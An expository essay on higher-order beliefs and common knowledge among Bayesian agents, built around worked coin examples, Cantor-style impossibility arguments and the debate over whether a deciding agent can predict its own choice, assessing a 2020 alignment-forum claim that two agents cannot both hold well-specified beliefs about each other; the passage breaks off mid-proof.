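# Common knowledge and the limits of Bayesian agents' beliefs about each other

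## What does it mean for two agents to hold beliefs about each other's beliefs?

A higher-order belief is a belief about another agent's belief. Someone who thinks it will rain has a first-order belief, while someone who thinks that a neighbour expects rain has a higher-order one, as does someone with a belief about what the neighbour thinks he expects. Higher-order beliefs matter when the right action depends on what other people will do, because people act on their beliefs. In a well-known example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells, a couple lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will look, and the other is choosing in the same way, so neither can choose a place without some view of what the other expects.

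David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. John Harsanyi built a mathematical model of players' beliefs about one another in 1967–68. The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in his book *Convention* in 1969, and Robert Aumann brought possible-worlds models into game theory in 1976.

Much of this work concerns Bayesian agents, which hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. If two such agents, A and B, have complete beliefs about each other, then A's belief about B seems to contain a belief about A, which contains a belief about B, and so on without end. In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah concluded from an argument of this kind that two agents cannot both have complete beliefs about each other. Stating his argument exactly requires some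 terms, which can be defined using the example of a single coin.

### One coin and two agents

Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it. B glimpses it as it lands, and B's glimpses are right three times in four. A sees nothing, but knows that B glimpsed the coin and how reliable B's glimpses are.

The *state of nature* is how the coin landed, a fact outside both agents that they are uncertain about. An agent's *memory state* is everything it has stored at a given moment, and it determines what the agent believes at that moment. B is in one of two memory states, "it looked like heads" or "it looked like tails". A has only one, since A saw nothing either way. A *possible world* consists of the state of nature and the memory state of every agent. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) uses nearly the same division for networks of computers. Its "global state" consists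 of the state of the environment and the "local state" of each agent, which encodes the information that agent has.

The coin story needs four possible worlds:

| World | Coin | B's glimpse | A's memory | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | saw nothing | 3/8 |
| 2 | heads | tails | saw nothing | 1/8 |
| 3 | tails | heads | saw nothing | 1/8 |
| 4 | tails | tails | saw nothing | 3/8 |

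The last column is a *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before it observes anything. The numbers follow from the fair coin and the three-in-four glimpse. A and B have the same prior, called a *common prior*, so any difference between their later beliefs comes from what they observed.

*Updating* is the step from the prior to a belief. The agent drops every world that does not fit its memory state and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the new probability of any event E, after learning any information I, as p(E and I) divided by p(I). If B glimpsed heads, worlds 2 and 4 drop out. Worlds 1 and 3 remain, with probabilities 3/8 and 1/8, which add to 1/2, so B now assigns heads probability 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. Had B glimpsed tails, the same calculation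 would give 1/4. A has no worlds to drop, so A's probability for heads stays at 1/2.

Each world also fixes B's memory state, and with it B's belief about the coin, so A has a belief about B's belief too. In worlds 1 and 3, which together have probability 1/2, B's belief in heads is 3/4. In worlds 2 and 4 it is 1/4. A therefore thinks B is equally likely to be fairly confident of heads or fairly confident of tails, which is a second-order belief. B has one too, because A's memory state is the same in all four worlds, which makes B certain that A's belief in heads is 1/2. A is certain that B is certain of this, so A's third-order belief is partly about its own first-order belief. An agent's belief about nature, its belief about the other's belief about nature, and so on through all orders make up its *belief hierarchy*.

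The choice of worlds builds in assumptions that are easy to miss. A has not peeked in any of the four worlds, so B cannot suspect A of peeking, and A cannot worry that B suspects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a small game in which Ann and Bob each pick one of two actions. If the model has one world for each pair of choices, Ann knows that Bob does not know her choice. The modeller has to add a fifth world, in which Bob has found out her choice, before Ann can consider that possible.

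Shah's argument depends on the last term from the coin example, *well-specified*. A belief is well-specified if the truth is among its hypotheses and has positive probability. A's belief about B is well-specified as long as the real situation is one of the four in the table, even if it is an unlikely one. Suppose B had secretly filmed the toss and was certain of the result. B isn't certain about the coin in any of those four situations, so A's belief about B is not well-specified, and updating within the table can't fix it. A's belief about the coin itself is still well-specified, because it includes both heads and tails.

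In games with many rounds, the truth about the other agent includes its strategy, the rule it follows for choosing actions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, start from the fact that a Bayesian player learns to predict the others if its prior gives positive probability to their play. They then describe the same circularity as in the coin story: each player needs beliefs about its opponents' strategies, which presumably depend on how the opponents reason about that player's strategy.

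### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

In models of this kind, an agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every world consistent with its memory state. This is slightly stronger than believing the fact with probability one, because a prior may give probability zero to a world that is consistent with the agent's memory and in which the fact is false. When every world has positive probability, as in the table, the two are equivalent.

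Suppose a referee privately shows A that the coin is heads, then does the same for B. Both know that it is heads, but A may not know that B has looked. If the referee instead lifts the cover on the table while A and B both watch, and each sees the other watching, then A knows that B knows, B knows that A knows that B knows, and so on without end. In the first case everyone knows the fact, which philosophers also call *mutual knowledge*, while in the second the fact is *common knowledge*.

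The difference between the two can change what people do, even though nobody in the second case learns more about the coin. An old puzzle, which J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, shows this. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each diner can see the others' faces but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them has a messy face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone with a messy face has wiped it clean.

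Suppose there are two diners, A and B, both with messy faces. Before the cook speaks, both know that at least one face is messy, because each can see the other's. But A does not know that B knows this. For all A can tell, A's own face is clean, in which case B could not know that anyone is messy. After the cook's announcement, A knows that B knows. Nobody moves at the first ring. A then reasons that if B had seen a clean face, B would have concluded that B's own face was messy and wiped it. B did not, so A's face must be messy. B reasons the same way about A, and both reach for their napkins at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could work out that their own face was messy, however many rings they heard, even though the cook told them only what each already knew.

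The same argument works for more diners, but it takes more steps. If k of them are messy, no one wipes their face for the first k − 1 rings, and all k messy diners wipe theirs at the k-th.

The definition of common knowledge counts these levels. Write E(F) for "everyone knows F". Then:

- E¹(F) is E(F): everyone knows F.
- E²(F) is E(E(F)): everyone knows that everyone knows F.
- In general, Eᵏ(F) is E(Eᵏ⁻¹(F)).
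- F is common knowledge if Eᵏ(F) holds for every k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Fagin and colleagues apply this count to a parallel version of the puzzle, in which a father talks to children with mud on their foreheads. When k children are muddy, "at least one of you is muddy" holds at level k − 1 but not at level k before the father speaks. His statement makes it hold at every level. The children need only level k, one more than they had, so the puzzle does not strictly require common knowledge.

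A public announcement creates common knowledge only if the listeners already have some common knowledge about each other. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses derive the children's common knowledge from the assumption that it is already common knowledge that all of them know whatever the father announces in public. If one child suspected another of not listening, the announcement would not become common knowledge.

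Each level is at least as demanding as the one before, so the set of worlds in which Eᵏ(F) holds can only shrink or stay the same as k grows. If there are finitely many worlds, the set must eventually stop shrinking, and all higher levels then hold in the same worlds. In the coin story, for instance, it is common knowledge that A saw nothing, because this holds in all four worlds, so both agents know it in all four worlds, and the same is true at every higher level.

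### The claim of April 2020

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Jesse Clifton (2020) considers several developers, called principals, who each deploy an AI agent to act on their behalf. He argues that even if the principals agree on what would be a good outcome for all, things can go badly for everyone, because their agents may follow strategies from different equilibria (sets of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone) or start from different priors about each other's private information.

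Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, posted a draft of his summary and opinion as a comment under the post. He preferred to describe the trouble in another way. What an agent should do depends heavily on who its partner is, the agent may not know this well, and if it is wrong it can do arbitrarily badly. An agent with a well-specified Bayesian belief about its partner would escape these problems, he noted, but both agents could not be in that happy position at once. His argument for this took up one sentence. Spelled out, it has these steps:

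1. Suppose A has a well-specified Bayesian belief about B.
2. Suppose B likewise has a well-specified Bayesian belief about A.
3. B's beliefs are part of what B is, and B acts on them. So A's belief about B has to cover B's belief about A.
4. B's belief about A has to cover A as A really is, and that includes what A believes.
5. So A, by way of B, has a Bayesian belief about A itself.
6. No agent can have a Bayesian belief about itself.
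7. So the suppositions in steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

Steps 3 and 4 fill in the reasoning that Shah left to the reader. His sentence ended "then A has a Bayesian belief over itself, which is impossible", but he gave no reason for the impossibility claim in that draft. After Clifton objected that the summary had misread his set-up, Shah wrote a second draft of the opinion and changed "impossible" to "usually impossible". He did not say which cases he meant to exempt.

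Michael Dennis quoted the original sentence and replied that there are ways around the problem. The most common, he said, is to give every agent a belief over the same set of worlds, where each world includes both the state of nature and the memory states of all the agents. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs then follow from beliefs about worlds. He added that the agents must agree beforehand on which memory states are possible, or at least hold beliefs over sets that they can combine into a single set of all possible worlds.

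Shah thanked him and removed the passage. Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, published on 8 April 2020, includes the opinion about not knowing one's partner but not the impossibility claim, so the argument remains only in the comments.

Clifton sided with Dennis, but wrote that standard game theory avoids the infinite regress by specifying a common prior, and that choosing this prior was the problem he had raised. Dennis replied that he had meant something weaker. Two agents can have well-specified beliefs about each other without a common prior, as long as they agree on a common set of possibilities "or something effectively similar". If their priors differ, their beliefs nest to any depth and the whole hierarchy may be worth reasoning about, but every level is well defined. He added that much of the hierarchy collapses if they share a prior.

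## Where does the argument that mutual beliefs are impossible hold, and where does it fail?

The coin story is a counterexample to the claim as Shah worded it. In all four worlds, both agents' beliefs about each other are well-specified, and A is also certain of its own probability for heads. Step 6 of the argument, that no agent can have a Bayesian belief about itself, is therefore false as a general statement.

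This refutation is somewhat unsatisfying, because A has only one memory state and B has nothing to find out about it. The intuition behind the argument is about room in memory. If A's memory has to contain a picture of B that includes B's picture of A, then A apparently has to be bigger than B and B bigger than A. Whether this is so depends on what it takes for one agent's belief to "cover" the other agent, the term that steps 3 and 4 rely on.

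### Counting memory states

Suppose that A must be able to become certain of both the side of the coin and B's memory state, whatever they are. A then needs a different memory state for each combination, because it cannot be certain of two combinations at once. So if B has m memory states, A needs at least 2m. If B must meet the same requirement, it needs at least twice as many states as A, or at least 4m. But B has only m, so two finite agents cannot both meet the requirement. A memory of k bits has 2ᵏ states, so each agent would need at least one bit more than the other.

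The argument depends on the coin and on the agents' memories being finite. Without the coin, two agents of equal size can each be able to become certain of the other's memory state. Number the states of both from 1 to m, and let each agent's state i be the one in which it is certain that the other is in state i. Adding the coin makes this impossible for finite memories, because each agent would need twice as many states as the other. It remains possible if each agent has infinitely many states, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A's state 2i can be the one in which A is certain of heads and of B's state i, and A's state 2i + 1 the one in which A is certain of tails and of B's state i. B's states can follow the same scheme.

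A stronger requirement is that A be able to hold every possible belief about the coin and B. If we ignore probabilities, a belief is just the set of combinations of coin side and B's memory state that A considers possible. If B has m memory states, there are 2m combinations and therefore 2²ᵐ sets of them. A cannot rule out every combination, which excludes the empty set, so A needs at least 2²ᵐ − 1 memory states.

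If B has 1 memory state, A needs 3, because A can consider only heads possible, only tails possible, or both possible. For B to be capable of every belief about the coin and an A with 3 states, B needs 2⁶ − 1 = 63 states. To match a B with 63 states, A needs 2¹²⁶ − 1, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷. The required number keeps growing because matching an agent with m states takes 2²ᵐ − 1 states, which is more than m for every m ≥ 1. Each agent would therefore need more memory states than the other.

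This time infinite memories don't help. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that any set has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler use his result in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* to show that no model of two players' beliefs can contain all of them. The version of the argument below is for two agents with infinite memories and leaves out the coin, which would only add to the beliefs that A needs.

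1. One of the agents has no more memory states than the other. Say that it is A.
2. Give each memory state of A a partner among B's memory states, so that no two share a partner and one of B's states, z, has none. An infinite set can always spare one member.
3. Each memory state of A considers some set of B's states possible. That set either includes the state's own partner or leaves it out.
4. Let D be the set that contains z and the partner of every A-state that leaves its own partner out.
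5. Suppose that some state of A considers exactly the states in D possible. If its partner is in D, then by the definition of D this state leaves its partner out, so the partner is not in D. If its partner is not in D, then this state does leave its partner out, so the partner is in D. Either way there is a contradiction.
6. So no memory state of A considers exactly D possible.

Adding a memory state to A for the missing belief only creates a new pairing with a new D. If A gains so many states that it ends up with more than B, then B is the smaller agent and the argument applies to B.

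The proof is sound, but it requires an agent to be able to represent every possible belief, which is extreme. When beliefs are probabilities, a finite agent cannot do this even for the coin alone, because the probability of heads can be any number between 0 and 1 and a finite memory can distinguish only finitely many of them. The agent can still have beliefs about the coin, so failing to meet the requirement does not rule out having beliefs.

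### What escapes the count

An agent that can hold only some beliefs does not need a memory state for each belief it cannot hold. In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) works through a small example with two players, Ann and Bob, and two stacks of coins worth $2 and $1. Ann can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, or pass both to him. If she passes, the larger stack grows to $4 and Bob has the same choice. If he passes too, the smaller stack grows to $3 and Ann chooses again. If she passes a second time, Bob gets $6 and Ann gets $3.

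Ann has one memory state in this model and Bob has two (Brandenburger follows Harsanyi in calling them *types*). Ann is certain that Bob will pass and that he is in the state labelled u. In state u, Bob is certain that Ann will pass on her first turn and thinks she is equally likely to take the money or pass on her second. He is also certain of her memory state, since she has only one. In his other state, he is certain that she will pass and then take the money. These few beliefs determine the whole belief hierarchy. For instance, Ann is certain that Bob gives probability 1/2 to her passing twice.

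The model contains the loop that, according to Shah's argument, makes mutual beliefs impossible. Ann's memory state fixes a belief about Bob's state u, and state u fixes a belief about Ann's memory state. As Brandenburger puts it, a type of Ann "ends up referring to itself". Yet every belief in the model has a definite value that one can read off. Suppose that Bob really is in state u and intends to pass, and that Ann intends to pass and then take the money. Both then have well-specified beliefs about each other, and each is making the best choice given those beliefs. Ann expects $4, rather than the $3 she would get by passing again, and Bob expects $4.50, rather than the $4 he would get by taking the money.

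The drawback is that Ann and Bob can hold only the beliefs in the model. Ann has no memory state in which she expects Bob to take the money, so if he is about to take it, she is wrong and can't discover this by reflecting. This limitation also applies to any other agent with a finite list of hypotheses, including hypotheses about the weather.

Brandenburger and Keisler describe a case in which each player has infinitely many memory states and a language with finitely or countably many basic terms, none of which refers to what either player considers possible. Every statement is a finite string of symbols, so the statements can be numbered, and there are enough memory states to give each satisfiable statement a state in which the player considers possible exactly the situations that fit it. None of these statements describes Cantor's set D. But Brandenburger and Keisler also prove that gaps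 reappear once the players can use ordinary logic to talk about each other's beliefs.

Probabilities offer another way out, even though they fit badly into a finite memory. Suppose that each agent's memory state is a point on the number line, and that its probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that for any endless list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. An agent's belief about the other's position is then determined by how much probability it places at or below each fraction. The probabilities of intervals follow by subtraction, and those of more complicated events follow by addition. Since the fractions can be numbered, the whole belief amounts to an endless list of real numbers. Writing their decimals in rows and reading off the digits along the diagonals combines the list into a single real number.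 Including the coin doubles the list, but it still fits into a single real number.

So there are no more beliefs of this kind than there are points on the line, and each agent has enough memory states for all of them. The same is true for every uncountable *standard Borel* space, a class that includes most of the infinite spaces used in probability theory. Cantor's argument doesn't conflict with this, because it counts arbitrary sets. The positions that a countably additive belief doesn't rule out form a closed set, which is a set that includes its own boundary points, and the line has no more closed sets than points.

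Having enough states does not guarantee a model in which the beliefs fit together. The existence of a universal type space, Heifetz and Samet's term for a type space that contains all the others, requires a separate proof.

Storing a description of another agent is also different from having a separate memory state for everything that agent might be. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that face an agent inside the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the argument from size. To model its surroundings in every detail, such an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and the model would be as big as the whole agent. But they add that an agent smaller than the world might still know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, even if it could work out the consequences only roughly.

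Descriptions can be much shorter than what they describe. The expression "2¹²⁶ − 1" takes a few characters, although no computer could list that many memory states. A description can even include itself. For example, anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction: `Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"` Programmers call a program of this kind a *quine*, and the same trick lets two programs each contain the other's full text. Demski and Garrabrant use it in a toy example where an agent and its universe refer to each other.

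A short description can't supply the current contents of a large memory. If B stores a thousand random bits, A needs a thousand bits to know them all, and the count of memory states applies again. Even with B's program, A may be unable to predict what B will do, because A may lack the time to run the program, or the program may do the opposite of whatever A predicts. These difficulties seriously limit what A can find out and compute, but they don't show that A's belief about B is ill-defined.

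### Beliefs about one's own present beliefs

Shah's argument would still succeed if beliefs about oneself were impossible for some reason other than size, but there is no such reason for an agent's present beliefs. The agent believes the same things in every world that fits its memory state, so it is certain that it believes them without having to store a second copy of its beliefs inside the first.

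Game theorists usually treat this kind of self-knowledge as part of being rational. *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1999) lists the standard conditions: an agent never believes both a statement and its negation; when it believes something, it believes that it does; and when it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. The paper illustrates these with a model of two worlds, one where the earth is flat and one where it is not. In both, the agent considers only the flat world possible. In the world where the earth is not flat, the agent is therefore wrong about the earth but right about its own beliefs. It satisfies all three conditions, which shows that they are consistent.

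Battigalli and Bonanno then separate what the agent believes from what its information rules out. The agent still believes that the earth is flat, but its information now rules out neither world. It knows what it believes and believes that it is right, but it does not *know* that it is. An agent can therefore know all its own beliefs without being infallible about anything else.

### Does choosing rule out predicting one's own choice?

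An agent's beliefs about its own next action are more contentious. If B's belief about A covers A's next action, and A has a belief about B's belief, then A seems to need some view about its own next action while it is still deciding. Some philosophers deny that a deciding agent can have such a view, or at least that it should. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* quotes a 1977 passage in which Wolfgang Spohn called it absurd to suppose that people have probabilities for things under their own control.

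In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the view. On the weak thesis, an agent that is choosing does not assign probability zero or one to any of its options. On the strong thesis, it assigns them no probabilities at all.

Some mathematics supports the weak thesis. A common way to calculate an action's value is to condition on taking it, which means dividing by its probability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this gives 0/0 when the agent is certain not to take the action.

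They also describe a stranger failure, in which an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof of a statement like "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x larger than y. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it could prove the statement in which x is 5 and y is 0. It would then take the five and get $5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. With enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five. The failure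 comes from how this agent works out what would happen if it acted otherwise. An agent that compares its options in another way could know the same facts about itself without harm.

Spohn's case for the strong thesis begins with bets. We normally infer an agent's probabilities from the odds it will accept, but this fails for bets on its own actions. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent slightly prefers action Y to action X, but would do X for an extra gain of more than 4. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does X, the agent gains 5, so it should take the bet and do X. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains the agent only 2, so it should refuse. Its willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the odds, so there are no odds from which to infer a probability.

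Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument, based on betting. Suppose red wine is worth 10 to an agent and white wine 8, and the agent is offered a bet that pays 5 if it chooses red. Even at a price of 5, taking the bet and choosing red is worth 10 + 5 − 5 = 10, more than the agent can get by choosing white. So it should be willing to pay 5 for the bet, and if betting odds measure probability, it is certain that it will choose red. On Levi's version of the weak thesis, white is then no longer one of its options. The rules of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out, and he takes this to be a good reason for the agent not to assign probabilities to its own choices.

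Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take the bet *and* choose red is not the same as being willing to take the bet. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if unsure of swerving. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the combination, so that doubt cannot arise.

I doubt that the exchange about combinations settles anything, because both sides still assume that betting odds measure the strength of a person's beliefs about their own actions.

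Hájek gives an everyday case where probabilities and betting odds differ. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz likewise argues that an offer to bet on one's own action changes how likely the action is, so in this case the betting odds don't match the probability.

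Hájek also objects to the idea that a rational agent must already be certain of choosing the better option. The agent may doubt its own rationality. Even if it is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and it deliberates to find out.

Spohn argues more simply that an agent's probabilities for its own actions have no use, because it picks the action it likes best, however likely or unlikely that action was. Rabinowicz answers that an agent may well have had a probability for the action beforehand, based on good evidence, and that starting to deliberate gives it no reason to discard that evidence. The probability could also save effort, since the agent has little reason to think hard about an unattractive option it will almost certainly reject. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply which concedes that "I am likely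 to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but holds that the probabilities are harmless as long as they are not used to calculate what each action is worth.

What matters most for mutual beliefs is that a ban on these probabilities would not stop at the agent's own actions. Rabinowicz notes that the ban spreads to every event whose probability depends on the action. Suppose that B has tried to predict whether A will go left or right, and that A thinks B is right nine times in ten, whichever way A goes. If A gives probability 0.66 to B's having predicted "left", the rules of probability fix A's probability for going left:

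(0.66 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7

If A is not allowed to hold the probability of 0.7, it is not allowed to hold the 0.66 either, and the 0.66 is a belief about B's memory. Levi accepts this consequence. In Newcomb's problem, someone chooses from boxes that a good predictor has filled according to a forecast of that choice. Levi concludes that if he is right, this is not a proper decision problem.

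This is the closest the dispute comes to vindicating Shah. The better B predicts A, the more closely B's memory depends on what A will do, and the more of A's belief about B the ban covers. But the ban applies only while A is choosing, and it doesn't cover A's conditional beliefs. A can still think that if it goes left, B has probably predicted "left", and Rabinowicz points out that such beliefs are enough to work out what each action is worth. Levi also accepts that an agent can coherently assign probabilities to its own options while it deliberates, though he says they are useless to the deliberation.

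Part of the disagreement may be verbal. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* concludes that the philosopher James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, holds a principle about a deciding agent's evidence that amounts to the same thesis. Hájek instead takes from Joyce the point that a deciding agent has evidence about its choice that onlookers lack, namely its own inclinations. He thinks it would be odd if onlookers could have probabilities for the choice while the best-informed party could not. Hájek and Levi disagree less about whether such probabilities are possible than the titles of their papers suggest.

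### Putting choices into the possible worlds

Meanwhile, game theorists had found a way to include choices, although philosophers still disagreed. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, starts from the principle that a Bayesian should be able to assign probabilities to everything, including a player's choice of strategy. A possible world then specifies what each agent does as well as what it knows.

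Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach a junction, and each can yield or go. If both yield, each gets 6. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, each gets 0. There are three possible worlds, each with prior probability 1/3: both yield, only A goes, or only B goes. Each driver's memory state includes its own choice but not the other's.

When A is about to yield, two worlds remain, and B is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding gives A an average of (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, while going would give (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5. When A is about to go, it is certain that B will yield, so going gives it 7, while yielding would give 6. In every world, the action A is about to take gives it the highest expected payoff, and the same is true of B. This arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no agent would gain by departing from its own part if it knew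 that part and how likely the others' parts were given its own. Aumann proved that if the agents share a prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise their expected payoffs, they must be in a correlated equilibrium.

A's prior assigns probability 2/3 to A yielding, which violates the strong thesis if A is already deliberating. By the time A acts, it is certain of its choice, which violates the weak thesis. Yet the calculation never produces 0/0, and the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* shows why. Each agent makes the same choice in all the worlds it cannot tell apart with its information. To test whether that choice is rational, the proof replaces it with another and keeps the other agents' choices and their probabilities fixed, so it never conditions on an action that the agent will not take.

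Levi objects that his thesis rules out a common prior over everyone's actions, and therefore Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium. Rabinowicz rejects the thesis but agrees that accepting it might cause serious problems here, and says he does not know whether the common prior assumption could be relaxed. But this is an objection to the model as an account of deliberation. The model is mathematically consistent, and in it A and B simultaneously have well-specified beliefs about each other's memories, beliefs and actions.

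Shah's claim is therefore true of two finite agents if each must have a separate memory state for every combination of an outside fact and the other's memory. It is true of agents of any size if, for any set of the other's memory states, each must be able to consider exactly those states possible. For an agent in the middle of choosing, there is a serious argument that some beliefs about a partner who predicts it are idle, but not that they are incoherent. But the claim is false for the well-specified beliefs Shah wrote about, which only have to give the truth some positive probability. These arguments also don't support changing "impossible" to "usually impossible", because none of them shows that such beliefs are rare.

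## How does a shared set of possible worlds give both agents definite beliefs?

In the method Dennis described to Shah in 2020, agents assign probabilities only to possible worlds, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs follow from those probabilities.

Some notation makes this exact. Let a(w) and b(w) be the memory states of A and B in world w, let α be A's prior over worlds, and let β be B's, which may or may not equal α. An *event* is a set of worlds, such as all those in which the coin landed heads. In world w, A's probability for an event E is

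α(E | a(w)) = α(E and a(w)) ÷ α(a(w)),

where a(w) on the right stands for the set of worlds in which A has that memory state. B's probability for E is β(E | b(w)), which works the same way. Every memory state needs a positive prior probability, or the formula divides by zero.

B's probability for E can differ from world to world, because b(w) can. For any number q, the worlds in which it is at least q form a set:

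B(E, q) = {v : β(E | b(v)) ≥ q}

A set of worlds is an event, and A has a probability for every event. In world w, A's probability that B's probability of E is at least q is therefore

α(B(E, q) | a(w)).

The worlds in which A's probability for B(E, q) is at least r form another event, A(B(E, q), r). B's probability for that event, β(A(B(E, q), r) | b(w)), is a third-order belief. Applying the same formula to each new event gives the higher-order beliefs. Battigalli and Bonanno treat belief without numbers in the same way, with an operator that turns each event into the event that the agent believes it. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* has a numerical version, in which an agent "p-believes" an event if it gives the event probability at least p. This allows statements such as "1 p-believes that 2 p-believes E".

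### Eight worlds

Suppose A and B both glimpse a fair coin. A's memory matches the coin with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of the coin's side, A's memory and B's memory. The world where the coin is heads and both remember heads has prior probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. For now, A and B share the same prior over all eight worlds.

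| World | Coin | A remembers | B remembers | Prior | A's probability of heads | B's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | heads | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | heads | heads | tails | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | heads | tails | heads | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | heads | tails | tails | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | tails | heads | heads | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | tails | heads | tails | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
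| 7 | tails | tails | heads | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | tails | tails | tails | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If A remembers heads, worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6 remain, and their probabilities add to 0.5. The coin is heads in worlds 1 and 2, so A assigns probability (0.36 + 0.09) ÷ 0.5 = 0.9 to heads. B remembers heads in worlds 1 and 5, so A assigns probability (0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 0.5 = 0.74 to B remembering heads. A therefore has the second-order belief that B's probability of heads is 0.8 with probability 0.74, and 0.2 with probability 0.26.

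A's third-order belief depends on B's beliefs about A. If B remembers heads, worlds 1, 3, 5 and 7 remain. A remembers heads in worlds 1 and 5, so B gives probability 0.74 to A's probability of heads being 0.9. If B remembers tails, worlds 2, 4, 6 and 8 remain, and the same calculation gives (0.09 + 0.04) ÷ 0.5 = 0.26. When A remembers heads, it gives probability 0.74 to B remembering heads and 0.26 to B remembering tails. A is then certain that its own probability of heads is 0.9, but on average it expects B to give this a probability of only 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.62.

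The same table also gives the fourth and all higher orders of belief. Each agent's glimpse takes up one bit of memory, and together the two bits determine every order of both agents' beliefs. To calculate these beliefs itself, A would also need the table, or just the figures 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, from which it could rebuild the table, but it would not need a copy of B that contains a copy of A. If A stores those figures, it stores them in all eight worlds, so they do not distinguish one world from another and the table needs no extra rows.

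### When B has a different prior

The formulas allow α and β to differ. Suppose that B starts with probability 0.6 for heads, while A still starts with 0.5, and that they agree about how reliable the glimpses are. If B remembers heads, its probability of heads is now

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.857.

If B remembers tails, it is 0.12 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.273.

To form a second-order belief, A uses α to work out how likely B is to be in each memory state, and β to work out what B would believe in that state. So if A remembers heads and knows B's prior, A gives probability 0.74 to B's credence in heads being 0.857 and 0.26 to its being 0.273. Third-order beliefs change too, because B uses β to work out what A probably remembers. B gives probability of about 0.786 to A's credence in heads being 0.9 if B remembers heads, and about 0.318 if B remembers tails. These beliefs are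 as definite as before, although A and B have no common prior.

However, A does need to be right about β, B's prior for heads. If A wrongly takes it to be 0.5, A thinks B's probability for heads must be 0.8 or 0.2, when it is really 0.857 or 0.273. A's belief about B is then not well-specified.

If A is unsure which prior B has, the table can include that uncertainty. B's memory state then records both its glimpse and whether its prior was 0.5 or 0.6, which makes sixteen worlds. If A remembers heads and thinks the two priors are equally likely, whatever the coin and the glimpses, it assigns probability 0.37 to each of 0.8 and 0.857 as B's current probability of heads, and 0.13 to each of 0.2 and 0.273. A's uncertainty about B's prior is now part of its uncertainty about B's memory, which the formulas already cover. Whether both agents must take the larger table for granted is a separate question.

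### Partitions and common knowledge

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) gives each agent a *partition*, which divides the set of worlds into blocks that do not overlap. The agent learns only which block contains the actual world. In the coin example, A's blocks are {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 7, 8}, and B's are {1, 3, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 8}. Aumann does not mention memory, but each of these blocks contains the worlds in which the agent has one particular memory state.

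Aumann needed a precise definition of common knowledge for his theorem that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". The usual definition has infinitely many levels, but his needs only one set of worlds. It merges overlapping blocks from A's and B's partitions until no two blocks overlap, which gives a coarser partition called the *meet*. An event is common knowledge in a world if it includes the whole block of the meet that contains that world.

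Aumann shows as follows that this agrees with the usual definition:

1. A knows E if E includes A's block.
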